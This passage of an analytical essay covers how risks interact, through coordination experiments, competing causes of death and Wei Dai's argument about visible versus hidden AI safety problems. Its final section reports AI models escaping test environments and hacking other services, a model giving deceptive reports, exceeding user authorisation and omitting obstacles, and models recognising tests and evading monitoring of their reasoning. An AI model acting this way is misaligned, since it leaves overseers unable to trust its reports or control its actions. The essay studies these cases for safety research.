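For most existential risks, though, the game exaggerates how much each community has to trust the others. Each community's work keeps most of its value even if the others fail, as in the earlier example of two donors' 10% risks. The problem closely resembles Van Huyck's game only if the risks are very large, such as 90% each.

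Later experiments found several ways to prevent the collapse or reverse it.

- Roberto Weber, in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (2006), started with pairs and slowly added people who had seen how the earlier rounds went. Some of the resulting large groups kept up much higher effort than groups that started large.
- Jordi Brandts and David Cooper, in *A Change Would Do You Good* (2006), raised the reward for coordinating after groups had already failed. Effort improved, small increases worked as well as large ones, and most of the improvement lasted after the researchers lowered the reward again.
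- Andreas Blume and Andreas Ortmann, in *The Effects of Costless Pre-play Communication* (2007), let players announce what they intended to do. The announcements were not binding, but they made high effort much more common.

These remedies have plausible counterparts outside the experiments. Laboratories could publish their safety records, so that newcomers see what others already do. A foundation could offer countries extra money for a few years if they all meet a biosecurity standard. Governments can also help one another directly, which the students in Van Huyck's experiments could not do. For example, a rich country can pay for better locks in a poor country's laboratories.

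The hope that each community will fix its own risk is therefore reasonable where the risks are moderate and people can see what the others are doing. It is much less reasonable where success requires hundreds of organisations to behave well and nobody can check on them. It also does not cover a risk that no community has taken on, and the experiments did not test that case, because every task had somebody in charge of it.

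### From the laboratory to governments

The incentives in these studies were small. A wrong answer cost Elga's participants nothing and most of the others less than a few dollars. Larger stakes might make people think harder, but a government's main advantage is that it can employ someone to do the multiplication. An official who has a spreadsheet and a month, rather than two minutes, shouldn't make the same mistake as the volunteers.

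The managers in the car experiment showed the strongest preference for the weaker link, which is a little evidence that professional experience doesn't help. However, they were answering a five-minute survey without colleagues or advisers, and only 67 of them remained in the analysis.

Participants in the experiments also had information that governments lack. They knew each probability and exactly what their money would buy, and most knew that the risks were independent. If a government is unsure whether a risk is 1% or 10%, that uncertainty is a much bigger problem than working out how to combine the risk with others.

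Some of what counted as an error in the laboratory may be good policy elsewhere. Elga and colleagues told participants that every dollar achieved the same reduction in risk. Most real programmes have diminishing returns, so a habit of spreading money fairly evenly would work quite well for them. Participants may have applied that habit in an experiment designed so that it would not work.

Government budgets are also set by many people rather than one. Ministries defend what they spent last year, and legislators respond to the disaster that voters remember. *Stage 1 Registered Report*, a plan for a study of collective decisions under extinction risk, proposes to compare individuals with groups whose members must decide whether to cooperate. The groups would be closer to how governments work, but players would still be spending their own money on their own survival in the game, while ministers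 mostly spend other people's money on dangers that may arrive after they leave office.

Lay intuitions could still affect policy through elections. If voters share the bias that Lewis and Simmons found, they will be reluctant to fund work on a danger that seems hopeless, even when that work would save as many lives as a popular programme. Even a politician who knows that both would save the same number of lives may decide that the popular programme is politically safer.

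## Mortality data: preventing one cause of death when others remain

Medicine has often removed one cause of death while leaving the others in place. Vaccination has made measles deaths rare in many countries, but the people it saves are still at risk from accidents, other infections and, later in life, heart disease. This is the closest observable parallel to removing one existential risk, because a person's life, like the history of a species, ends at the first fatal event.

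### The Taeuber paradox

In *What Difference Would It Make If Cancer Were Eradicated?*, the demographer Keyfitz (1977) compared the immediate and long-run effects of a cure. About 350,000 Americans a year were dying of cancer at the time, and a cure would have prevented nearly 18% of all deaths in its first year. But everyone dies eventually, so in the long run just as many people would have died as before, many of them from heart disease. Keyfitz called this the Taeuber paradox, after Conrad Taeuber, who had drawn attention to it.

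The benefit of eliminating cancer depends on how long the people saved would live before dying of something else, which a count of deaths doesn't measure. The usual calculation removes cancer from the death rates at each age and then recalculates life expectancy. For American men at 1964 death rates, eliminating cancer would raise life expectancy by only 2.265 years, or about 3%.

The average gain from a cure for cancer is small, at 2.265 years, partly because most men would gain nothing from it. If 18% of men would otherwise have died of cancer, the gain is about 12.6 years for each of them. A patient would consider that an excellent result, even though he would still die of something else.

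For improvements smaller than a complete cure, Keyfitz uses a measure called H,

H = −∫ l(a) ln l(a) da / ∫ l(a) da,

where l(a) is the chance of living to age a. If death rates fall by 1% at every age, life expectancy rises by about H percent. H is 1 if the death rate is the same at every age, 0.5 if the number of survivors falls in a straight line, and 0 if everybody dies at exactly the same age. For American men in 1964 it was about 0.2, because most of them already lived to old age and then died within a few decades of one another.

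H is also the sum of a separate figure for each cause of death. The table shows the percentage by which men's life expectancy would rise if 1% of the deaths from each cause were prevented.

| Cause of death | 1930 | 1964 |
|---|---|---|
| Respiratory tuberculosis | 0.019 | 0.001 |
| Other infectious and parasitic diseases | 0.025 | 0.002 |
| Influenza, pneumonia, bronchitis | 0.037 | 0.008 |
| Cancer | 0.019 | 0.030 |
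| Heart, circulatory and kidney disease | 0.064 | 0.084 |
| All causes, including those not listed | 0.327 | 0.207 |

The total fell by more than a third. Keyfitz explains that the infections medicine had brought under control used to kill people who would otherwise have had long to live, while the remaining causes kill at similar ages late in life. Yet the figure for cancer rose by about 60%, partly because fewer men were dying of infections before they reached the ages at which cancer is common. Higher cancer rates may also have contributed. There was less left to gain from medicine as a whole, but a given proportional reduction in cancer deaths had become more valuable.

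Keyfitz suggests using these figures to set priorities in medical research. If the same money would prevent either 3% of cancer deaths or 1% of heart disease deaths, the cancer project would add 0.09% to men's life expectancy and the heart project 0.084%, so the two are almost equally good.

He also points out that the years gained by eliminating two causes together differ from the sum of the separate gains. Suppose a man would die of cancer at 70, of heart disease at 73 if cancer did not kill him, and of something else at 85 if neither did. Curing cancer gives him three more years. Preventing heart disease gives him none, because he still dies of cancer at 70. Doing both gives him 15 years, which is 12 more than the sum. Those 12 years run from the later of the two prevented deaths, at 73, to his death at 85. In other cases this extra gain can be zero, but it is never negative, so the two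 cures cannot be substitutes if the goal is a longer life, as long as neither cure changes when the other disease would have killed him.

Keyfitz's calculation assumes that people saved from cancer are otherwise as healthy as other people their age. He thought they would probably be more vulnerable to heart disease and other illnesses, so he treated his figures as upper limits. In the extreme case, cancer and heart disease might just be two ways that ageing cells fail. Curing one would then achieve little, and researchers should work on the shared cause, ageing itself.

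### Do children saved from measles die of something else?

Keyfitz's concern is more serious for young children in poor countries. If measles mostly kills children who are already weak, a child saved by the vaccine may die of diarrhoea or pneumonia a few months later. Epidemiologists call this replacement mortality.

As a rough illustration, suppose that 100 of every 1,000 unvaccinated children die before the age of five, 20 of them from measles. If a vaccine prevents those 20 deaths, and the children are as healthy as the rest, one or two of them will die of something else and about 18 will reach the age of five. If half of the 20 are instead too frail to survive that long, the other 10 will still reach five, and the vaccine saves nobody only if all 20 die of something else before then.

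A team working in Kasongo, in what was then Zaire, raised this possibility in 1981, when the survival advantage of children vaccinated against measles seemed to shrink as they grew older. The shrinking advantage is weak evidence of replacement, because measles is most dangerous to very young children and the vaccine has fewer deaths to prevent as they grow up. For replacement to cancel the early benefit, vaccinated children would later have to die at a higher rate than unvaccinated ones.

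A much larger study in Matlab, a rural area of Bangladesh, found no sign of this. *Impact of measles vaccination on childhood mortality in rural Bangladesh* (Koenig, Khan and colleagues, 1990) compared 8,135 vaccinated children with the same number of randomly matched unvaccinated children, all aged 9 to 60 months, from March 1982 to October 1985. Mortality was as much as 46% lower among the vaccinated children, who had better survival in both the short and long term.

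The size of the difference is a reason for caution. Preventing measles deaths could not by itself reduce mortality by 46% unless measles caused nearly half of all deaths at these ages. One explanation is that measles weakens children who then die of other infections, so the vaccine prevents those deaths too. Another is that the vaccinated children were already more likely to survive, since families who accept a vaccine may also be richer or quicker to take a sick child to a clinic. Matching can only remove differences that researchers have recorded.

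The same problem affects a comparison from a community where health workers examined and vaccinated children in December 1979. Over the next year, vaccinated children died at a rate of 18 per 1,000, compared with 51 per 1,000 among unvaccinated children who had been absent from the examination. The unvaccinated children did not die of measles, so protection against measles cannot explain the gap. The gap may instead reflect why children missed the examination, such as illness or their families moving in search of work.

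Comparing vaccinated children with each other avoids some of these difficulties. In Guinea-Bissau, vaccination teams visited each area only once or twice a year, so a child's age at vaccination depended largely on the date of the visit. *Reduced childhood mortality after standard measles vaccination at 4-8 months compared with 9-11 months of age* uses this variation, and reports that mortality up to the age of five was 37% lower among children vaccinated at 6 to 8 months than among those vaccinated at 9 to 11 months. Better protection against measles did not account for the difference. However, the study included only 563 children, and the 95% confidence interval for the reduction was 3% to 59%.

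According to *Non-specific beneficial effect of measles immunisation*, a review of mortality studies from developing countries, if the vaccine also protects against other causes of death, countries would have to keep vaccinating even after eradicating measles, unless they could produce the same benefit another way.

Vaccinated children in Matlab kept a large survival advantage for years, which is fairly good evidence that other causes of death did not replace all the measles deaths prevented. The evidence that the vaccine also prevents deaths unrelated to measles is much weaker. Either way, the number of deaths attributed to a disease overstates the benefit of preventing it if the people saved are unusually frail, and understates it if the disease also makes its survivors more vulnerable to other dangers.

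### How one cure can encourage others

People may also respond to a cure by taking more care to avoid other dangers. Dow, Philipson and Sala-i-Martin (1999), in *Longevity Complementarities under Competing Risks*, argue that governments and international organisations underestimate the benefits of programmes against a single disease because they ignore this response. In their theory, a lifetime is the shortest of the times at which each cause would kill,

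T = min(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ).

A person dies of whichever cause comes first, so postponing any other cause wastes effort. A sensible person therefore works on postponing the first cause until the next is equally close.

Suppose one disease would kill someone at 60 and another at 70, and this person has enough time and money to postpone either death by four years. They spend everything on the first disease and live to 64. A government programme then postpones death from the first disease to 75. If the person keeps spending on the first disease, they die of the second at 70. If they switch to the second, they live to 74. The programme therefore adds ten years of life instead of six, even though the person has stopped taking precautions against the disease it targets.

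In reality, nobody knows when each disease would strike, but the incentive is similar. Suppose that a newborn has a 20% chance of dying from tetanus and an independent 20% chance of dying from causes that its mother could halve by eating better during pregnancy. Eating better raises the baby's chance of survival by 8 percentage points if tetanus remains a threat, and by 10 if a vaccine has removed it. A mother who would make the sacrifice of eating better for a gain of 9 points but not for 8 will do so only if she has the vaccine. Her baby's chance of survival then rises from 64% to 90%, whereas the vaccine alone would have raised it to 80%.

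If the risk from tetanus were only 2%, eating better would add 9.8 percentage points without the vaccine and 10 with it, so very few mothers would change their minds. The response to the vaccine should therefore be strongest where the risk from tetanus is very large, just as the interaction between existential risks matters most when at least one of them is large.

Dow and his co-authors tested the prediction using data on tetanus vaccination and birth weight. An earlier version by Dow, Holmes and colleagues also presents data on neonatal tetanus vaccination as evidence that protection against one disease encourages people to fight others. Birth weight is a useful measure because a tetanus vaccine has no obvious direct effect on it. If vaccinated mothers have heavier babies, they may have looked after themselves better because they expected the baby to live. But a clinic that provides the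 vaccine may also give advice about diet, and women who seek out vaccination may already be more careful. A link between vaccination and birth weight supports the theory only to the extent that researchers can rule out these explanations.

The prediction also depends on how people make health decisions. The economist Fwu-Ranq Chang looks for the conditions under which investments against different diseases are complements, and warns that some investments may become substitutes if those conditions fail. For instance, a family that spends its savings on treating one illness may have too little left to prevent another.

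Governments have weaker reasons than mothers to respond this way. A mother who eats better can expect her own child to benefit, whereas protection from existential risk is a public good. Removing one existential risk would make reducing the others more worthwhile, but that does not mean anyone would do it.

Progress against one disease can raise the value of progress against another, even if nobody changes their behaviour. The economists Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel argued in 2006 that people are willing to pay more for a cancer treatment if they are likely to survive heart disease, because they can expect to live longer afterwards. In the earlier example, curing cancer gave a man three more years because heart disease would have killed him at 73. If better treatment postponed his death from heart disease to 80, the same cure would give him ten. If he valued each year equally, he would be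 willing to pay more than three times as much for it.

### What death records cannot show

All these calculations depend on when people saved from one disease would have died of another, which death records do not show. Suppose a woman dies of cancer at 60. Without the cancer, she might have died of heart disease at 61 or at 90. A cure would have given her one more year or thirty, but her death certificate would be the same either way.

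More death certificates would not show whether causes of death are independent. *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* (Tsiatis, 1975) describes each cause by the age at which it would kill if it were the only danger. It proves that for any record of ages and causes of death, there is a set of independent causes that would have produced exactly the same record. A model that assumes independence can therefore always fit the data, so a good fit is no evidence that the assumption is true.

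His example has two diseases, with the chance of escaping the first until time t₁ and the second until time t₂ given by

exp(−0.1t₁ − 0.2t₂ − δt₁t₂),

where δ (delta) determines how strongly the two are related. If δ is 0.02 and the second disease disappears, 37% of people survive for ten units of time. A researcher who had perfect data on deaths from both diseases, but assumed that they were independent, would predict 14%. Here the assumption makes a cure look less useful than it is, whereas Keyfitz expected it to make a cure look more useful. Death records alone cannot show who is right.

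Without assuming anything about how the causes are related, researchers can still estimate a range for the risk from one cause if another were removed, but the range is usually wide. Suppose that by the age of 60, 10% of people have died of cancer and 15% of heart disease. If heart disease had not existed, anywhere from none to all of that 15% might have died of cancer by 60. The chance of not dying of cancer by 60 would therefore be between 75% and 90%.

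A drug that affects only heart disease changes who remains alive to die of cancer, so the resulting change in cancer deaths gives some information about how the two diseases are related. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) sets out conditions under which data on influences like this overcome Tsiatis's problem.

Some decisions don't require knowing how the causes of death are related. *Nonparametric regression with dependent censoring or competing risks* (2026) considers two factors that affect only one cause. The ratio of their effects on overall survival equals the ratio of their effects on survival of that cause, because the unknown relationship with the other causes multiplies both effects equally and so cancels out. By the same logic, a funder could rank two small projects that affect only pandemic risk without knowing how pandemics are related to nuclear war. Comparing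 either project with one on nuclear war is harder.

The missing information is an even bigger problem for existential risks. A list of thousands of extinct civilisations and what destroyed them would still not show how much longer each would have lasted if it had avoided that catastrophe.

### Progress against cancer

In 1971 President Nixon declared war on cancer. By 2000 the age-adjusted death rate from cancer was about the same as in the early 1970s, and many people considered the war a failure. Over the same period, the death rate from cardiovascular disease, which includes heart attacks and strokes, had fallen dramatically. In *Bounds in Competing Risks Models and the War on Cancer*, Honoré and Lleras-Muney (2006) investigated whether that fall could be hiding progress against cancer.

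Adjusting cancer death rates for age accounts for heart disease survivors growing older, but not for other cancer risks they may have. Smoking and obesity contribute to both diseases, so someone who survives a heart attack thanks to treatment may be more likely to get cancer than others of the same age. Better heart treatment could therefore keep the cancer death rate high even as cancer treatment improves.

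Honoré and Lleras-Muney assume that progress between 1970 and 2000 multiplied everyone's time until death from cancer by one number and their time until death from cardiovascular disease by another. They do not assume that the two diseases are independent. For each pair of numbers, they use a computer to check whether some relationship between the diseases could have produced the deaths recorded in both years. The pairs that pass give the range of possible answers.

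In a draft of the paper, Honoré and Lleras-Muney (2004) estimate that the time until death from cancer increased by about 10% for white men and 20% for white women. When they assume that causes of death are independent, they find increases of only about 6% and 9%. The difference is even larger for lung cancer, which shares a major cause, smoking, with heart disease. When they assume independence, the time until death from lung cancer seems to have fallen in every group they studied. Without that assumption, they estimate that it rose by about 17% for white men and 13% for white women.

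The published supplement, Honoré and Lleras-Muney (2006), estimates how much progress against cancer raised the chance that someone who had reached 45 would live past 75, with and without the progress against cardiovascular disease. The figures are in percentage points.

| Group | With cardiovascular progress | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 2.7 to 10.8 | 0 to 2.2 |
| White women | 2.9 to 11.1 | 0 to 2.5 |
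| Black men | 1.6 to 6.5 | 0 to 1.8 |
| Black women | 2.2 to 9.7 | 0 to 1.9 |

In three of the four groups, even the lowest estimate with cardiovascular progress is above the highest estimate without it. The results for black Americans are less reliable, partly because of errors in recorded ages. These results are weaker evidence that progress against the two diseases is complementary than they appear, because the model guarantees that the interaction cannot be negative. To live past 75, a person has to escape both diseases, and the model does not allow progress against one to affect the other. The data can therefore only show how large the interaction is.

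The size of this interaction is quite uncertain. In the 2004 draft, progress against cancer added about 2.3 percentage points to white men's chance of living past 75 whether or not cardiovascular disease had improved, so there was almost no interaction. Without the assumption that progress multiplied everyone's time until cardiovascular death by the same number, most of the draft's ranges for cancer are so wide that the time until death could have halved or more than doubled. Of twelve estimates, only the one for white women from 1970 to 2000 still shows definite progress.

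Kim (2023), in *Partially identifying competing risks models*, re-examined the trends with another method and extended data, and found different patterns. It seems safe to conclude that assuming causes of death are independent can seriously distort the apparent progress against one of them. It is less clear how much progress there was against cancer.

The supplement also updates Keyfitz's question. It estimates that, given the cardiovascular progress up to 2000, eliminating cancer would have added 0.3 to 1.37 years to the life expectancy of white men who had reached 45, and 0 to 1.2 years for white women. These figures are low partly because they leave out years lived after 80, when many people saved from cancer would benefit.

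### How far the parallel goes

The gains in these studies are small largely because people age. A man saved from cancer at 75 has a high and rising chance of dying from something else. Humanity may have no comparable limit on its lifespan. If a species faced the same total risk every year, and one cause accounted for 18% of it, removing that cause would increase the species' expected lifetime by 22%, compared with about 3% for American men in Keyfitz's example. The Taeuber paradox is therefore a poor reason to expect little benefit from removing an existential risk, though it would be a better reason if the remaining risks kept growing over the centuries, as they do for an ageing person.

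A population also contains many lives, so a vaccine that prevents one death per hundred children will save about 10,000 of every million, and researchers can compare death rates to see whether it worked. Some of those children will die of something else, but others will live for decades, so a second danger rarely cancels the whole benefit. Humanity has only one future, so lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point will probably make no difference to what happens, although the expected benefit can still be enormous. Nobody will be able to tell afterwards whether it made a difference.

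The parallel holds well in one respect, which is that delaying death is valuable even if another cause follows. Doctors consider it worthwhile to save a patient who will die of something else ten years later, because those ten years matter to the patient. If preventing a pandemic delayed human extinction by only twenty years, because a nuclear war then killed everyone, eight billion people would still gain up to twenty years of life each. That benefit would be tiny compared with a future lasting millions of years, but larger than anything medicine has achieved.

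## AI developers' release decisions: solving the visible problems first

Progress on an AI safety problem might shorten humanity's future by changing when developers release a system. If they are holding the system back because of a problem they can see, solving that problem may lead them to release it while problems they cannot see remain. By contrast, curing one disease may do little for a patient who has several, but it rarely makes the patient die sooner.

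Wei Dai, who made this argument in a November 2025 post, calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can readily understand it. They are unlikely to release a system, or allow its release, while such a problem seems unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders may go ahead with a release without noticing it. Simpler names for the two kinds of problem are visible and hidden.

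An AI ignoring its users' instructions is a visible problem, since any executive can see why that is bad. When readers asked for examples of hidden problems, Dai listed the ones he had tried over the years to make easier to understand. Many are philosophical, including whether AI systems will be any good at philosophy. That could matter a great deal if people come to rely on their advice about ethics.

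Dai therefore prefers work on hidden problems, because that work doesn't bring the release forward. It is also more likely to be neglected, since problems that are hard for leaders to see are often hard for researchers and funders to see too.

### When progress does harm

The argument works only if developers respond to visible problems, and a toy model can show how strongly they must respond. Suppose a powerful AI system has one visible problem and one hidden problem, and humanity will survive the system's release only if somebody has already solved the hidden one. The chance that somebody has solved it is 30% if developers release the system early and 60% if they release it late. An unsolved visible problem halves the chance of survival at an early release, but a delay gives developers enough time to solve the visible problem. Let d be the chance that an unsolved visible problem delays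 the release.

If researchers solve the visible problem, developers release the system early and humanity has a 30% chance of survival. If researchers make no progress, the chance is

(1 − d) × 15% + d × 60% = 15% + 45% × d.

The two are equal when d is one third. Solving the visible problem helps if d is lower and does harm if d is higher.

| Chance of delay (d) | Survival if the visible problem is unsolved | Survival if researchers solve it | Effect of solving it |
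|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15% | 30% | +15 points |
| 10% | 19.5% | 30% | +10.5 points |
| 33.3% | 30% | 30% | None |
| 50% | 37.5% | 30% | −7.5 points |
| 100% | 60% | 30% | −30 points |

The one-third threshold comes from the invented numbers. More generally, let E and L be the chances that somebody has solved the hidden problem by an early or a late release, and let m be the fraction of the survival chance that remains if developers release early with the visible problem unsolved. Progress then helps only if

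d < E(1 − m) / (L − mE).

| Change to the example | Progress helps if d is below |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| The visible problem is certain to be fatal at an early release | 50% |
| The visible problem lowers survival by only a tenth | 9% |
| Delay raises the chance of solving the hidden problem to 40%, not 60% | 60% |
| Delay does nothing for the hidden problem | 100% |

Dai's argument is therefore strongest for faults that embarrass developers without being very dangerous. If a chatbot's offensive remarks were the only thing stopping a reckless company from releasing it early, it might be better if nobody fixed them. The argument is much weaker for a visible problem that could itself kill everyone.

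Delay also exposes humanity to other dangers in the meantime. A 10% risk of extinction from these dangers would lower the chance of survival with late release from 60% to 54% and raise the threshold to 38%. The risk would have to be 50% to cancel out what the delay gained on the hidden problem.

In this model the two problems are complements, so strongly that solving the visible problem can reduce the chance of survival while the hidden one remains. At a d of 50%, the reduction is 7.5 percentage points. If somebody had already solved the hidden problem, the same work would raise the chance of survival by 25 points, from 75% to 100%.

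Making the hidden problem visible has a similar effect. Suppose developers who see that it is unsolved delay release with probability d, as they do for the other problem. Once researchers have solved the first problem, the chance of survival is 30% + 30% × d, which is at least as high as 15% + 45% × d for every d. So in this model, solving visible problems does no harm once developers can also see the hidden one.

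Dai goes further and says that making a hidden problem highly visible is almost as good as solving it. That is true only if developers will almost certainly wait until the problem is solved. If d is 50%, the chance of survival is 45% with one fixed delay and 65% if developers who delay wait for a solution. It would be 100% if researchers had solved both problems before the early release. Dai's main recommendation, like his warning, therefore depends on a high d.

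### Objections and replies

Several readers of the post doubted that developers wait for problems to be solved before releasing a system. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to push leaders to deploy a system even if someone clearly showed them a 20% chance of catastrophe. If these readers are right, d is low and work on visible problems is valuable, because developers would otherwise release their systems with those problems unsolved.

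If developers would solve a visible problem themselves before release, an outside researcher who solves it first mainly saves them time. One reader found much of Dai's argument in a 2023 talk by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. Shlegeris chooses projects by asking how technical research done now could improve the plans of a company already being as careful as it can. On that approach, the best problems to work on are ones the company has not yet noticed but will take seriously once it does.

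Problems also become visible gradually. While leaders only half understand a problem, trying to solve it may be a good way to show them that it is real, so a researcher need not choose between solving it and publicising it. Dai would presumably reply that the balance shifts over time. He warns that work on a problem can quickly go from good to harmful once that problem is visible and others remain hidden, and he wants researchers to be ready to change direction when that happens. This advice is sound in principle but hard to follow, because nobody can observe when leaders would start to delay a release.

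Another objection, which Dai attributes to Christiano, is that solving a visible problem may be a necessary step towards solving a hidden one. For example, researchers may have to learn to align today's models before they can align far more capable ones. In the toy model, suppose that practice on the visible problem raises from 30% to 45% the chance that the hidden one has been solved by the time of an early release. Progress on the visible problem then helps as long as d is below two thirds. Dai accepts that such connections exist but asks whether some even less visible problems would be safer and more valuable to work on.

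AI systems might also solve the hidden problems after their release. One reader argued that many of the philosophical problems matter only once AI is far more capable than people, so humanity will have to hand them to AI systems that are already aligned. In that case, an early release would do much less harm than the toy model assumes. Dai also sees some hope in AI advisers, but worries that it may be much easier to make an AI seem good at philosophy than to make it actually good at it. People could then trust its advice too much and be even less likely to notice the hidden problems.

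Some hidden problems may not be dangerous. Another reader suggested that the longer people discuss a problem without clearly explaining how it would cause a catastrophe, the less likely it is to cause one. That is reasonable if people have really tried to explain this, and the reader sensibly proposed recording how many hours they had spent trying. If almost nobody has studied a problem, the lack of a clear explanation is weak evidence that it won't cause a catastrophe.

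Some people were also suspicious of the general form of Dai's argument. It resembles a claim against making straightforward improvements because other people will respond badly to them, and such claims could justify neglecting almost anything. Dai answered that the usual case against making AI more capable has the same form, since a more capable system is dangerous mainly if somebody deploys it too soon or fails to secure it. The comparison is fair up to a point, but capabilities research builds the dangerous system itself, while safety research also removes a danger. This direct benefit is why the threshold for d is above zero.

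### Other ways alignment work could increase risk

Earlier release is one of at least four ways alignment work might backfire. Methods that fix visible problems may also make hidden ones worse. One critic's main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. This makes a model more helpful and polite, but it can also reward answers that merely look right to raters. The model's visible behaviour could then improve while its errors became harder to detect.

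Alignment research can also make AI more capable. A method that gets a model to follow complicated instructions makes the model safer to use and more useful to anyone building the next one. This effect doesn't depend on whether leaders delay releases because of visible problems, so it would exist even if d were low.

The remaining concern is that alignment work makes a dangerous approach to AI seem inevitable. If safety researchers spend their careers preparing for systems built like today's, other people may stop considering slower or different approaches. This seems the weakest of the four concerns, because companies have strong commercial reasons to build on current methods and would probably continue even if safety researchers worked on something else.

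All four effects are possible, but none is a reason to avoid alignment work in general. Each depends on details that researchers can sometimes test, such as whether a training method removes errors or hides them.

### What developers did in 2026

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, made most of the relevant decisions in 2026. In July, its models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, a model it was developing, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in its safety policy.

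OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the company's response. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. OpenAI said the new security work had caused great cost and delays to its research, and it estimated that monitoring alone would add roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored activity.

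Two details in that account fit Dai's argument quite well. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous and had not covered every training run in which a model could use tools. After the incident it extended the monitoring, which made a neglected risk visible. It also prioritized safety and alignment research when moving work into the more secure environments. The delay gave people time to work on safety, as the toy model assumes.

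A second pause followed in September. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that on 20 September an AI agent in training reached a public chatbot, although it was not supposed to have internet access. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. Under OpenAI's August rules, staff were expected to pause an activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within half an hour of the most serious kind of alert. If this was such an alert, OpenAI responded much more slowly than its rules specified, which is a reason not to estimate d from written policies alone.

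OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, along with other work in which those models used tools. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them leave restricted environments, move between systems and reach the internet.

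The pause therefore exposed problems that nobody had seen, which supports the assumption that delay helps with hidden problems. The findings also support two of the objections to Dai, because work on a visible problem revealed hidden ones, and AI systems did much of the searching. But any security engineer would understand these flaws once they were pointed out, so the search is poor evidence about philosophical problems, which may stay hard to understand even after they are described.

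OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest to the one in the toy model. The company had planned to release Astra in October, but announced on 28 September that it had shelved it after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Astra behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond what users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on telling users about its work.

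In the same tests, GPT-6.1 Astra was less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Mint reports that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the danger of unauthorised actions. Reducing one fault may have made another worse, much as critics of reinforcement learning from human feedback fear. In this case the second fault showed up in testing, and OpenAI held the model back.

The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, about seven weeks after OpenAI shelved the earlier version. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it as the company's model for the hardest projects. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety report for the model, which found that it performed about as well on most alignment tests as GPT-6 Astra, the version released before the shelved one. But it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports to users,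 showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests.

OpenAI could see these problems and released the model anyway, with stronger monitoring and containment. One of them resembles a reason it had given for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, since both concern what a model tells users about its work. OpenAI hadn't necessarily lowered its standards, because GPT-6.2 Astra could be much better than the shelved model and still worse than GPT-6 Astra in this respect. But the release shows that developers don't have to fully solve a visible problem before releasing a model. They compare the problem with a threshold, and they can also decide that other safeguards make up for it.

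The signs that the model recognised tests are more worrying given Dai's argument. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, developers may believe they have solved a visible problem when they have only hidden it. thezvi goes further and treats similar scores on alignment tests as a step backwards, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. That is plausible, but the scores alone can't confirm it.

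Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, moved in the other direction in February 2026 by removing a commitment to pause from its safety policy. Such a commitment doesn't guarantee a pause, and a company can pause without one, but outsiders now have less reason to expect Anthropic to pause over an unsolved problem.

### Why a few decisions cannot fix d

The decisions by OpenAI look like a small sample from which to estimate d.

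| Decision in 2026 | Problem that OpenAI could see | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First training pause, announced 18 August | Models had broken out and hacked other companies | Two-week pause, with the largest run on hold for longer |
| Second training pause, from 20 September | An agent had reached the internet | 11-day pause |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | Deceptive reports and unauthorised actions | Shelved, with a replacement seven weeks later |
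| GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November | Omitted obstacles and some ability to evade monitoring | Released |

OpenAI held something back in three of these four cases. However, the first two were decisions about training, and a company can sometimes make up for a short pause in training without changing the release date. If only the last two count, the record is one delay in two decisions. Someone who started out with no idea what d was, and treated every value as equally likely, should then still think it could be anywhere from about 9% to 91%. (That is a 95% interval, and it assumes that the two decisions are independent and typical, which they probably aren't.)

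Three of the four decisions also came soon after public incidents or during the scrutiny that followed. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes growing pressure on OpenAI and its competitors after models had escaped their safeguards. A problem that has embarrassed a company in public is much harder to ignore than one in an internal memo. Suppose developers delay release for 90% of the visible problems that have caused a public incident and 10% of those that have not, and that one visible problem in five has caused an incident. Developers then delay 26% of the time overall, which is below the threshold in the toy model, but an observer who saw only the decisions after incidents would estimate 90%.

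The length of a delay matters as much as how often developers choose one. Suppose that raising the chance of solving the hidden problem from 30% to 60% takes two more years of steady progress. A seven-week delay would then add only about two percentage points. If seven weeks were still enough to solve the visible problem, progress on it would help unless d was above about 88%. Even if OpenAI's pauses show that it takes visible problems seriously, they aren't evidence that it would wait for years.

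One company's caution also may not delay the first release of a dangerous system. If three leading developers each have an 80% chance of holding back, and their decisions are independent, there is only a 51% chance that all three will. At 60% each, this falls to 22%. Their decisions are probably not independent, since a government order or a serious accident could make them all stop, and the fear of falling behind could make them all continue. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that GPT-6.2 Astra came out days before Anthropic's stock market debut. Competition is an obvious reason to expect d to be lower than one company's intentions suggest, though the timing doesn't prove that it hurried this release.

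Developers can also change their rules for which problems delay a release. Axios reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, the main document that sets its rules. An estimate of d from decisions in 2026 might therefore be out of date by the time a company has a system that could end humanity, when the danger and the profits at stake would both be much larger.

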